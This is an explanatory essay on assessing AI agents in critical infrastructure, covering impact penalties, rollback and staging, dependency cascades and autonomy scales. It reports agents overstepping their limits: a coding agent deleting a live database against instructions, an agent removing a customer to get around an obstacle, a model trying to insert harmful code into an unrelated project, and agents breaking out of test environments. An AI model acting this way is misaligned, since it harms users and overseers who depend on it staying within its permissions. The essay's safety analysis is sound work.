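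The choice of baseline caused more trouble. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the world with its starting state, their simulated agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is also irreversible. When they compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, another agent rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back where it would break. They therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that step and added a forecast of delayed effects. This worked in their small grid worlds, but the exact calculation requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, which is impractical in much larger environments. Doing nothing can also be harmful. If a self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, the penalty does not discourage it from spilling the passenger's coffee.

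Later researchers changed what the penalty measures. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, describes attainable utility, which measures how far an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. Because it counts gains in ability as well as losses, it also discourages the agent from amassing power. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues rewarded the agent for leaving possible future tasks achievable, and showed that in deterministic environments this gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

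Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) concluded in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that there was still no safe general baseline for tasks that need continuous control, and that impact measures could not distinguish harmful changes from harmless or welcome ones unless someone supplied the values to judge them by. An authority can't calculate relative reachability for a power grid or a benefits office, but it can still ask which options an action removes and what baseline to compare it with, the two questions behind the measure.

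### Undo for software agents, and its limits

Developers now often build an undo function into the software around an agent. The simplest method is a snapshot, a saved copy of the system from before the agent acted. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's record of the task together with the files and programs it was working on, so the record still matches their state.

Restoring a snapshot can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made an edit to a different paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. The later edit was lost in all four versions of the test. A method that removed only the agent's change preserved it. When both edits affected the same line, the careful methods left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

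Staging avoids some of this by holding back an agent's effects until something has checked them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent changes a private copy of the files while its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. The system then checks the whole task and either releases everything or discards it. In tests on 45 tasks that each led to a breach of policy, it stopped every breach before it took effect, while versions of existing defences adapted for the comparison stopped 14. A fixed delay works on the same principle. A bank might hold the first payment to a new recipient for a day, though this helps only if somebody checks the payment in that time. Delays don't work when an agent has to balance a power grid by the millisecond.

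Before acting, an agent can also check whether it could undo the action. *POLAR* (2026) repeats a standard definition from automated planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state. Its software searches for such a sequence and, according to Waghmare and Sufi, blocks the action if it scores too low for reversibility. A check like this might have stopped the gym agent, which removed a customer from the list before finding out that it could not add customers.

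All these methods work best inside the system that the operator controls. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own memory, which software can always roll back, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. According to the documentation of another system, *L3M* (2026), undo "cannot recall what the world already saw". A recipient may have read the message or copied the data, and many payment systems treat a settled transfer as final. Sending a correction or asking for the money back is a new action, and its success depends on someone else. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and that even fewer systems could undo outside effects.

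Mistakes that cross this boundary are common enough to matter. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2 percent of runs, and outsiders could see an unauthorised change in 7.6 percent. Even the best model made externally visible errors in 2.5 percent of runs. The tasks contained traps, such as two emails with the same subject, so ordinary office work would probably produce fewer errors.

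### Cumulative change

An assessor could rate every action correctly and still miss cumulative change, the large and sometimes permanent effect of many small actions together. Volume alone can cause it. Suppose an agent wrongly alters 500 records a day, and a clerk can restore each one in ten minutes, or about 50 a day. If the office notices after 30 days, the clerk would need 300 working days to correct all 15,000 records, and meanwhile other officials would be making decisions based on them.

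Those later decisions make the original errors harder to undo, and many can accumulate within days. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its exact earlier state but also destroyed the new row. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that when several agents are at work, reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

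A series of reversible steps can also remove the means of reversing them. For example, a benefits office might hand its caseworkers' tasks to an agent one at a time. In the first year, it could reverse any single transfer within a week because experienced staff would take the task back. Five years later, those staff may have left, and the office may have closed the course that trained their replacements. Each transfer is reversible only while enough experienced staff or training remains, and together the transfers remove both. An assessor who considered each transfer separately would have rated nearly all of them reversible.

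Some harm is visible only across a whole sequence of actions. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a computer failure, reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them, and posts a note to the team's chat. Each step is routine, but together they can expose the key. Chen and colleagues' system can catch this because it checks the complete task before releasing anything. It is less suited to the benefits office, where the change happens over five years and thousands of separate tasks.

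Reviews that look back only one step have a similar weakness. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, the agent incurs it once, for opening the door. After that, the broken vase counts as the normal outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, reviewers who compare each year only with the last can approve a series of small changes without ever measuring the total change.

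That paper's remedy is to compare the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. An authority would choose a fixed date, record which staff, skills and fallback existed then, and estimate what they would be now without the agent. Comparing the present only with the old record would also count changes the agent did not cause, as the starting-state penalty did in the sushi restaurant. For example, a newspaper's readers may lose trust in it for reasons unrelated to its AI agent. The authority can estimate roughly what would have happened anyway by looking at similar newspapers that don't use an agent, if some still exist.

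## Tracing how a minor failure can reach a core system

Suppose a water company lets an AI agent tidy the mailing list for its newsletter. An assessor rates the task as low in criticality because a late newsletter harms nobody. But the company uses the same list to warn customers when tap water is unsafe. The agent deletes phone numbers that look out of date, and nobody notices for months. Then sewage leaks into the supply, and several thousand households don't get the warning.

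The rating was too low because the assessor considered only the newsletter and not what else used the list. To correct ratings like this, an authority has to follow the links from each minor function to any critical function it could damage.

### Kinds of dependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly sorted these links into four kinds in a 2001 article. A system has a physical dependence when it needs another system's material output, as when a power station needs a railway to deliver its coal. It has a cyber dependence when it needs information, such as the readings a grid operator gets from control computers. Systems have a geographic dependence when the same local event can affect them all. For example, damage to a bridge can cut both the power line and the fibre-optic cable that hang beneath it, even though neither needs the other. Logical dependence covers any other link and often involves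 human decisions, as when cheap petrol leads more people to drive on holiday and congests the roads. The Virginia Department of Emergency Management still uses these four kinds in its guidance.

In Rome in 2004, a pipe that carried water to a cooling plant broke and flooded a telecommunications centre. The main power supply failed, and water kept the backup generators from starting. As a result, Fiumicino airport closed its check-in desks, services at banks and post offices were delayed, and the local power company lost its remote monitoring and control (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016, *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*).

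They also describe escalating failures, in which trouble in one system makes an unrelated failure elsewhere worse or slower to repair. If a storm had brought down power lines in Rome that day, the power company would have had to find the damage without its monitoring system. A fault in one system can therefore make an action harder to undo, even if the action never touched that system.

To rate a chain of dependences, Stergiopoulos and colleagues multiply the chances that the failure passes each link, and then multiply the result by the harm at the end, on a scale from 1 to 9. They add up the results for every system along the chain. With two links, the total is

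L₁ × I₁ + L₁ × L₂ × I₂

where L is the chance of passing a link and I is the harm it causes. Suppose a faulty mailing list has a 50 percent chance of disrupting the company's call centre, with a harm of 2, and a disrupted call centre has a 40 percent chance of delaying emergency repairs, with a harm of 8. The total is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 8 = 2.6. An assessor who stopped at the call centre would count only 1.0 and miss more than half the risk. If nobody can estimate the chances, the method sets them to 1, which assumes that every failure spreads.

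### Tight coupling and linked networks

The American sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, to try to explain why small faults become disasters in some systems but not in others. The book focuses on two properties. A system has complex interactions if its parts affect each other in ways that staff did not plan and cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if its steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so people have no time to step in.

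A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a lecturer who falls ill can teach the class another week. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such systems will eventually have serious accidents, however careful the staff are. Extra safety equipment may not solve the problem, since each new device can interact with the others.

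Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley were more optimistic. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and found organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. There is no agreed way to measure Perrow's two properties, so an assessor can't turn them into a score, but they still help in choosing a remedy. The mailing list is loosely coupled to the emergency warnings, since months may pass between a wrong deletion and the next contamination. A regular check could catch the error in that time, but would come too late in a tightly coupled system.

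Physicists later found that linking two networks can make them fail much more suddenly. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models a pair of networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node in one network depends on one node in the other. When some nodes in the first network fail at random, their partners in the second fail too. Any node that loses its connection to the main body of its own network also fails, and so does its partner. Failures pass back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

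Suppose links are random, each node has k of them on average within its own network, and a fraction p of the nodes survives the first failure. The fraction P that still works at the end satisfies

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

The formula for a single network is the same without the square. The square is there because a node in the linked system must be connected to the main body of both networks.

If k is 4, a single network that loses 40 percent of its nodes still has about 53 percent working, and it declines gradually, breaking up only after losing 75 percent. Two linked networks have about 46 percent working after an initial loss of 35 percent, but none after a loss of 40 percent. They collapse at a loss of about 39 percent. Just before that point, nearly a third of the nodes still work, so an operator who judged the danger by how much was still running would get little warning. *Cascading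 Failures in Complex Networks*, a 2020 review, draws the same contrast between gradual decline and abrupt collapse.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few highly connected nodes, or hubs, make a single network more robust to random failures but make linked networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node fails.

In the model, no node has a backup generator or a second supplier, and each node fails whenever something it depends on fails. Failures therefore spread more easily than in most real systems. Stergiopoulos and colleagues cite statistics compiled from media reports, which suggest that large cascades are more common than people expected but rarely reach systems four or five links from the initial failure. Journalists may have missed the most distant effects, so the real chains could be somewhat longer.

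### Five failures that spread

Two of the following failures were attacks and three were accidents. No AI agent caused any of them, but they show how a fault in a supporting function can reach a vital system.

| Failure | Accident or attack | Supporting function that failed | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | Accident | Alarm software in a control room | Electricity for about 50 million people |
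| NotPetya, 2017 | Attack | Updates to Ukrainian tax software | Shipping, parcel deliveries and hospitals |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Attack | Business computers | Fuel for the East Coast of the United States |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Accident | Updates to security software | Millions of Windows computers |
| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | Accident | Automatic management of internet addresses | Online services run from northern Virginia |

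On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stalled soon after 14:14. The control system went on collecting correct readings, but operators no longer got an alert when a line failed. At 14:41 the main server failed. The system moved its programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. While the servers were down, paper charts kept scrolling and repeating the last valid reading, and no operator seems to have noticed. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the control room, where the alarms still weren't working.

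Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A neighbouring company had already phoned about a fault on a shared line, but the operator had no matching alarm and dismissed the call. Another major line failed just before 16:06, and in the next five minutes the failure spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Some American customers waited four days for power, and estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

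FirstEnergy's system had no alarm to tell operators that the alarms had failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded the company could still have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. That is fair, but the alarm software still deserved a high rating, because operators had come to rely on it so heavily that they took the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was safe.

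NotPetya spread through M.E.Doc, a program that companies used to deal with the Ukrainian tax authorities. About 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses had it. Attackers took control of the program's update server and, on 27 June 2017, used it to send out malware that made files unrecoverable. Every installation of the malware came through those updates, according to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* (2017). The active infection lasted about three hours and twenty minutes, and Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone.

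International companies that did business in Ukraine suffered too. Maersk, the container shipping company, had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, which took ten days. Its staff handled 80 percent of the usual volume by hand in the meantime, SecurityWeek reports, but the attack still cost it between $250 million and $300 million. A hospital group in Pennsylvania lost its systems for surgery, radiology and cardiology for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).

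Better network separation could have limited the damage. A tax program has to exchange data with the tax office, but it doesn't need to reach a company's cargo systems. Cisco Talos advised companies with ties to Ukraine to put such software on a separate network and give it only the access it needed.

In the Colonial Pipeline case, managers stopped the critical function themselves. The company had about 950 staff (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*) yet supplied 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel (Transport Topics, *Colonial Pipeline CEO Defends Cyberattack Response*). On 7 May 2021 Colonial discovered ransomware, malware that locks up files until the victim pays, on its business computers. It shut the 5,500-mile pipeline to contain the malware (SC Media, *I did not like handing that money over to criminals*). Petrol prices rose and filling stations ran short. The company began restarting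 the pipeline five days later.

The pipeline safety regulator later alleged that Colonial had failed to plan adequately for shutting down and restarting by hand, and that this contributed to the national effects. Luczak's *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline* reports that the regulator proposed a $986,400 penalty. In Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly's terms, the dependence was at least partly logical, because the failure reached the pipeline through a decision. A diagram of the company's computer network might not have shown this dependence, so an assessor would have had to ask managers what they would do if they could no longer trust the business computers.

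On 19 July 2024, a mismatch between CrowdStrike's security software and a file the company sent to it crashed Windows on customers' computers. The software runs deep inside the operating system, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it files that describe new kinds of attack. One type of file could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Tests missed the mismatch because the test files allowed any value in the 21st place, so the software didn't need to read it. The first files that customers received worked for the same reason. The file sent on 19 July required a particular value there, so the software tried to read a 21st item and went past the end of the list in memory, which caused the crash.

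The fault disabled millions of devices, according to The Hacker News (2024), and stranded passengers at many airports, as The Independent reported. About 99 percent of the affected product's installations were back online ten days later. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists several missing checks, any of which might have caught this bug. A staged rollout, in which a company sends an update to a few computers first and continues only if they keep working, would have helped against unknown bugs as well. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for these files and lets customers choose when to install them. The files were separate from the AI models in its product.

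The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations, began in the programs that maintain the address record other computers use to find DynamoDB, one of the company's databases. One program draws up plans for the record, and three others apply them independently, so that the work continues if one fails. Late on 19 October 2025, one of the three was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but before it finished, a faster program applied a later plan. The slow program then overwrote the later plan with its old one. The faster program's routine clean-up deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the database with no address. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to do it by hand.

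This is close to what Perrow meant by complex interaction, because each program followed its rules and the damage came from their timing. The system was also tightly coupled, so the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours even though engineers restored the address in 2 hours and 37 minutes. While the database was unreachable, the software that manages AWS's physical servers lost its registrations for many of them. When the database returned, the software tried to renew so many registrations that they expired before it could finish. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) acknowledges that engineers had no established procedure for recovering from this. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because new machines didn't yet have their network settings.

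Correcting the address record took less than a fifth of the outage's total time, so an assessor who rated the record by its repair time would have underestimated how long the outage would last. AWS has since promised to add a check against applying wrong plans, improve its recovery tests, and limit how much equipment the health checks can take out of service.

### What AI agents add

An AI agent can pass on failures in all these ways, and shared-cause failures are more likely when many agents use the same model. Suppose ten water companies each use an agent that has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault in any given week. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten companies have one in the same week is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. If all ten use the same model and every fault comes from the model, the chance is 1 percent. Each company's own risk is the same in both cases,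 so it would see no difference by itself. But companies that normally lend each other repair crews would all need crews at once. CrowdStrike's customers were in a similar position, since they had all received the same file.

Agents also leave people less time to intervene. FirstEnergy's operators had well over an hour to understand the phone calls, but an agent that acts on a wrong reading may finish before anyone responds. Automation has already caused large losses this quickly in financial trading, and in the Iberian blackout of 2025 the grid collapsed within seconds. In Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem*, an analyst asks what will happen when AI agents amplify faults as Amazon's automation did. Agents may be harder to stop than AWS's programs were, because an agent can look for a way around an obstacle, as one did when it removed a stranger from the gym's waiting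 list.

Actions that are each permitted can also combine to cause harm. Suppose one agent keeps a water company's equipment register and wrongly marks a pump as retired. A second agent, which schedules maintenance, then cancels the pump's inspections, and a third stops ordering spare parts for it. All three have acted within their permissions, and none has sent a command to the pump, but the pump is now more likely to fail and harder to repair. People could also build such chains on purpose to get around a limit, so the rule that turns ratings into permitted autonomy has to cover deliberate chains as well as accidental ones.

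Agents have already caused trouble outside the setting their users intended. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database after being told to make no changes. A year later, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model from Anthropic tried to get harmful code into a real, unrelated software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports no resulting harm. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed cases of agents getting out of test environments and breaking into other systems.

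The institute ran its test with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on, so the result is a poor guide to how often agents do this in ordinary use. It is still relevant to rating systems because the danger came from what the agent could reach. An assessor who asked only what would happen if the test system stopped would give it the lowest rating, since hardly anyone relies on it. Instructions may not do much to prevent such attacks. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often.

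### A tracing procedure

To trace a function's effects, an assessor can start by listing everything the AI agent can write to. The agent's account permissions are better evidence of this than its assigned task, because an agent assigned to tidy a newsletter list may have permission to change the whole customer database. The assessor should also include indirect routes, such as a file that another program reads every night.

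The next step is to find out who relies on the results. Access records show which programs read the data, but staff have to explain what they use it for and what they would do without it. The systems that rely on it may be far away. During the AWS outage, some customers of another database service had trouble logging in from anywhere in the world because that service looked up user groups in northern Virginia. Lewis and Petit recommend working from both ends, with one analysis of whole systems and another of individual assets. An assessor could likewise start from the city's vital services and trace back to what they need, which may reveal links that nobody would find by starting from a newsletter.

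The assessor then lists what the function shares with other functions, including its model, software, supplier, login, network and building. The list should also cover the fallback. FirstEnergy's backup server was a separate machine, but it failed in the same way because it ran the same stalled program.

Finally, the assessor asks what happens if the function produces wrong results and keeps running. Engineers often plan for a system that stops responding but overlook the possibility that it will return wrong answers. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if it failed to respond. During the outage, that system responded with invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. An assessor can test for this by feeding false data into a copy of the system and timing how long people take to notice.

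For the water company's mailing list, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent write to? | The contact database, including phone numbers for emergency warnings | Raises it |
| Who relies on the database? | The emergency team, and a dialysis clinic that needs clean water | Raises it |
| What does the function share? | A model and a supplier with the call centre, which is the fallback for warnings | Raises it, because both could fail together |
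| What if the data is wrong? | The warning system reports that it has sent every message, and nobody sees who is missing | Raises it, because the error could last for months |

The simplest way to correct a function's rating is to raise it to that of the most critical function it can damage, unless an independent barrier would stop the damage first. Without that exception, almost every function would be in the top class, because nearly every office has some connection to a vital service. A barrier should count only if whatever caused the failure can't also disable it and staff have shown that it works. Maersk's staff showed they could work by hand, whereas Colonial, if the regulator is right, had not prepared well enough to do so.

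A barrier also has to work in time. Stergiopoulos and colleagues model harm as growing after a failure until it reaches its worst level, I, at step T on a ten-step time scale. At an earlier step t, the harm is I^(t/T) if it grows slowly, I × t/T if it grows steadily, and I × log_T(t) if it grows rapidly. Suppose the loss of the call centre would reach a harm of 9 after 48 hours, which is step 6. After three hours, or step 3, the harm would be 3 with slow growth, 4.5 with steady growth or about 5.5 with rapid growth. If staff could start a fallback within three hours, the assessor could use one of these figures instead of 9. The choice of growth rate is a judgement, so the assessor should record the reason for it.

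Removing the link is often easier than restricting the agent. The water company could give the agent a separate copy of the list for the newsletter and block it from changing the emergency numbers. The newsletter function could then keep its low rating, and the agent could work on it without a person's approval.

### How far to trust the result

Tracing will miss some dependencies. According to *System and Sector Interdependencies*, an American commission warned in 1997 that technical complexity could hide them until a major failure. The recent cases support this warning. AWS knows its own systems far better than an outside assessor could, but it had missed the timing fault and had no procedure for recovering its server manager. CrowdStrike's mismatch got through testing and several successful releases.

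Organisations know even less about each other's systems. Stergiopoulos and colleagues point out that operators usually assess their own organisation and may know or care little about threats from others. Their software combines many operators' assessments. Tests on random networks of up to 1,000 systems showed that it runs fast enough to be useful, but its results can only be as good as the operators' estimates. The researchers also ran it on data from real failures, but too few to give much confidence in its predictions.

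The five failures are a biased sample too, because investigators write long reports about faults that spread, and hardly anyone writes about the many that stop at the first link. The path of each failure also looks more obvious afterwards than it did to the people involved. CrowdStrike and AWS wrote the accounts of their own failures, though both give enough technical detail for other engineers to check much of the reasoning.

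Finding a path to a critical function is a stronger reason to raise a rating than finding none is to keep it low, because a trace can miss paths. An authority should repeat the trace whenever an operator changes a model, a supplier or an agent's permissions, since any of these changes can create a new path.

Some precautions work even against paths that nobody has found. If the water company has 200,000 customers and can't separate the two lists, it could stop the agent from deleting more than 1 percent of the entries in a day and alert a person when it reaches that limit. A sudden fault could then remove at most 2,000 customers before somebody looked. The limit wouldn't catch an agent that wrongly deleted 50 a day, or 1,500 a month. To catch that, staff could check whether 400 customers picked at random from last month's copy of the list are still on the current one. The sample would have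 about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing customer.

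## Choosing a scale of autonomy

Suppose a storm closes a port for a week while a freight company has 300 containers on their way there. The company has an AI agent that can track ships, compare other ports, and book and pay for trucks. A manager might describe the arrangement as "rerouting under human supervision", but an inspector couldn't tell from that phrase who proposes a new route, who chooses it or who makes the bookings. The phrase also doesn't specify who can stop a booking, how late they can stop it, or how much the agent may spend. A good scale of autonomy would answer all of these questions, but each of the scales engineers have published since the 1970s leaves some of them open.

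### From undersea vehicles to cars

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles that people operate from a distance. Murky water and delayed signals make direct control difficult, so it helps if a computer does part of the work. They described ten ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer. Their original table runs to three pages, and later writers usually shorten it to something like this:

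| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the person does the whole job |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if the person asks |
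| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. If the freight company's planner is asleep, an agent at level 5 books nothing, while an agent at level 6 waits for the deadline and then sends the containers. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the planner is told afterwards. The levels don't limit the size of the job, so an agent at level 7 might be moving one container or all 300.

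A single level also assumes that the computer has the same freedom throughout a job. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead divided a job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and let the designer set each stage anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The freight agent could collect ship positions and forecast delays by itself, suggest routes for the planner to choose from, and make all the bookings once the planner had chosen. An average of those settings would not show that a person chooses the route. An earlier experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), also found that the effects of automation depended on which part of the task the computer took over.

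The best-known scale comes from SAE, an engineering society that sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), revised in September, describes levels 1 and 2 as support for a driver who must supervise constantly. At level 3 the car drives itself under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an obvious malfunction. A level 4 car also drives itself only under defined conditions, but nobody has to take over to keep the risk down. A level 5 car can drive wherever a person could. The new wording describes the person's duties more clearly than the 2021 edition, which called level 3 "Conditional Driving Automation".

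The defined conditions are the part most worth copying for infrastructure. SAE calls them the operational design domain, according to the American standards institute (ANSI, 2018). For a car, they might be certain roads, speeds and weather. The freight company could let its agent handle only dry goods moving among three named ports, and only while its data on ship positions is less than an hour old. Outside those conditions, the agent would have to hand the job back.

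Other parts of the driving scale suit infrastructure less well. It covers the moment-to-moment work of driving and excludes strategic choices, but the freight company's main problem, which port to use, is strategic. It also excludes emergency braking because the system intervenes only for a moment, but in a power grid a momentary action can black out a city. Finally, the levels describe the role that designers expect a person to play, so an inspector can't conclude from the level that anyone is watching. In SAE's example, a driver who neglects to watch the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver.

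### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a scale for agents that use software. It defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, and treats this as a choice developers can make regardless of the agent's capabilities. Each level is named for the user's role.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
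|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request and may suggest steps | Plans the work and decides on every step |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves or refuses, and supplies things such as passwords |
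| 5. Observer | Plans, acts and gets around obstacles alone | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

The closed port shows how much the planner's position changes from one role to the next. As an operator, the planner goes through the list of containers and asks the agent how much spare capacity nearby ports have. The planner sees each answer before anything happens, and no container moves without the planner's instruction.

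As a collaborator, the planner might reroute 20 refrigerated containers of medicine and leave the other 280 to the agent. Both work from a shared plan. If the planner sees the agent booking trucks to the wrong terminal, the planner can take over and correct the booking.

As a consultant, the planner receives a proposed plan and some questions, such as whether the furniture can wait a week. The planner can pause the agent and ask it to use a different port, but may not be able to change a booking directly. Bookings the agent made before the pause still stand.

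As an approver, the planner decides beforehand which actions need permission, perhaps any payment above €10,000. The agent then picks the port itself, and the planner sees the plan but doesn't have to approve it. If each truck costs €900, the agent can book all 300 for €270,000 without asking permission, because each payment is below the limit. The planner can refuse a large storage bill that arrives later, but by then the containers are on the road.

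As an observer, the planner watches the bookings appear in a log and can intervene only by switching the agent off. If the planner did this after 140 bookings, 140 containers would be heading for a new port and 160 would have no plan, so the company would need staff ready to finish the job by hand.

The role names can mislead people writing rules. An agent has more autonomy with an approver than with a consultant because it asks the user less often, even though "approver" sounds stricter. The role is also weaker than human approval in the usual sense, which stops the AI from acting at all until a person agrees. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have trouble recognising which actions are consequential, and that users who have stopped paying attention may approve whatever it asks. They also count other AI agents as users, so a rule that merely required "an approver" would allow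 one agent to approve another's payments.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would give it a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The certifier would run its own tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes.

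A certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and setting. If the freight company gave its agent access to a new payment account, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though renewal could be faster for a minor update. Other developers and agents could also read the certificate. This would help a company that combines agents from several suppliers, since a group of level 1 agents would all wait for instructions, while people might struggle to steer or audit a group of level 5 agents.

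Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first tries a set of tasks with no help, and counts as level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. If it fails, a tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

This test can't distinguish an agent built to stop and ask for help from one that isn't good enough to finish alone. Nothing would stop the second kind from acting alone once its developer installed a better model, and the renewal rule would catch this only if the developer reported the change. A certifier should therefore also give the agent tasks that it can finish alone, leave its requests for approval unanswered, and check that it waits.

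### Permission and capability

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff at the oil company ExxonMobil, argues that scales modelled on the levels of driving automation tend to combine what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. The paper uses a separate scale for each. It compares an agent to an employee who is able to do a job but still needs a manager's permission.

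One permission scale runs from A1 to A5. At A1 an agent does a single task when a person calls on it, and at A2 it gives advice while people do the work. At A3 it carries out several steps under supervision. At A4 people set the goals and constraints but don't supervise the steps, and at A5 they set only the policy. A separate capability scale runs from C1, for example a model that recognises patterns, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. A system's capability level limits its permission level, so a C3 system can have at most A3. Reviewers then consider the risk and can choose a lower level. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

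ExxonMobil limits two working systems to one level of autonomy below what they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. Each of its component agents rates only C3, but the whole system rates C4, so assessing only the components would have underrated it. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It could operate at A3 but only gives advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

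The permission scale is less strict at A3 than it may appear, because an action needs only a person's approval, reversibility, or some other limit on the harm. An agent that waits for permission could therefore have the same level as one that acts at once and relies on an undo function. Zheng and colleagues also leave for future work how much the levels that reviewers assign vary between applications. Still, it is useful to rate permission separately from capability. If the freight company's agent gets a better model, its capability rating rises, but its permissions don't expand until somebody decides to expand them.

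### Autonomy and agency

An agent's freedom also depends on what it can reach. Feng and colleagues already distinguished autonomy from agency, giving the example of an agent that runs unsupervised but can use only a calculator. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turned agency into a scale of its own:

| Agency level | What the agent can touch |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only the text that somebody gives it |
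| 2 | Safe local tools, with no outside access |
| 3 | Outside sources, which it can read but not change |
| 4 | Outside records, through changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
| 5 | Outside records, through changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

In this scheme, an agent's autonomy depends on who has to approve its actions. Approval doesn't change whether an action can be undone, so a payment is no easier to recover because a planner approved it. An agent that scans new laws and posts summaries for staff can have high autonomy because it changes no official records. An agent that updates those records might have low autonomy and act only when an official tells it to. Safin and Balta argue that the less involved people are, the less an agent should be able to change, because there are fewer chances to correct its errors.

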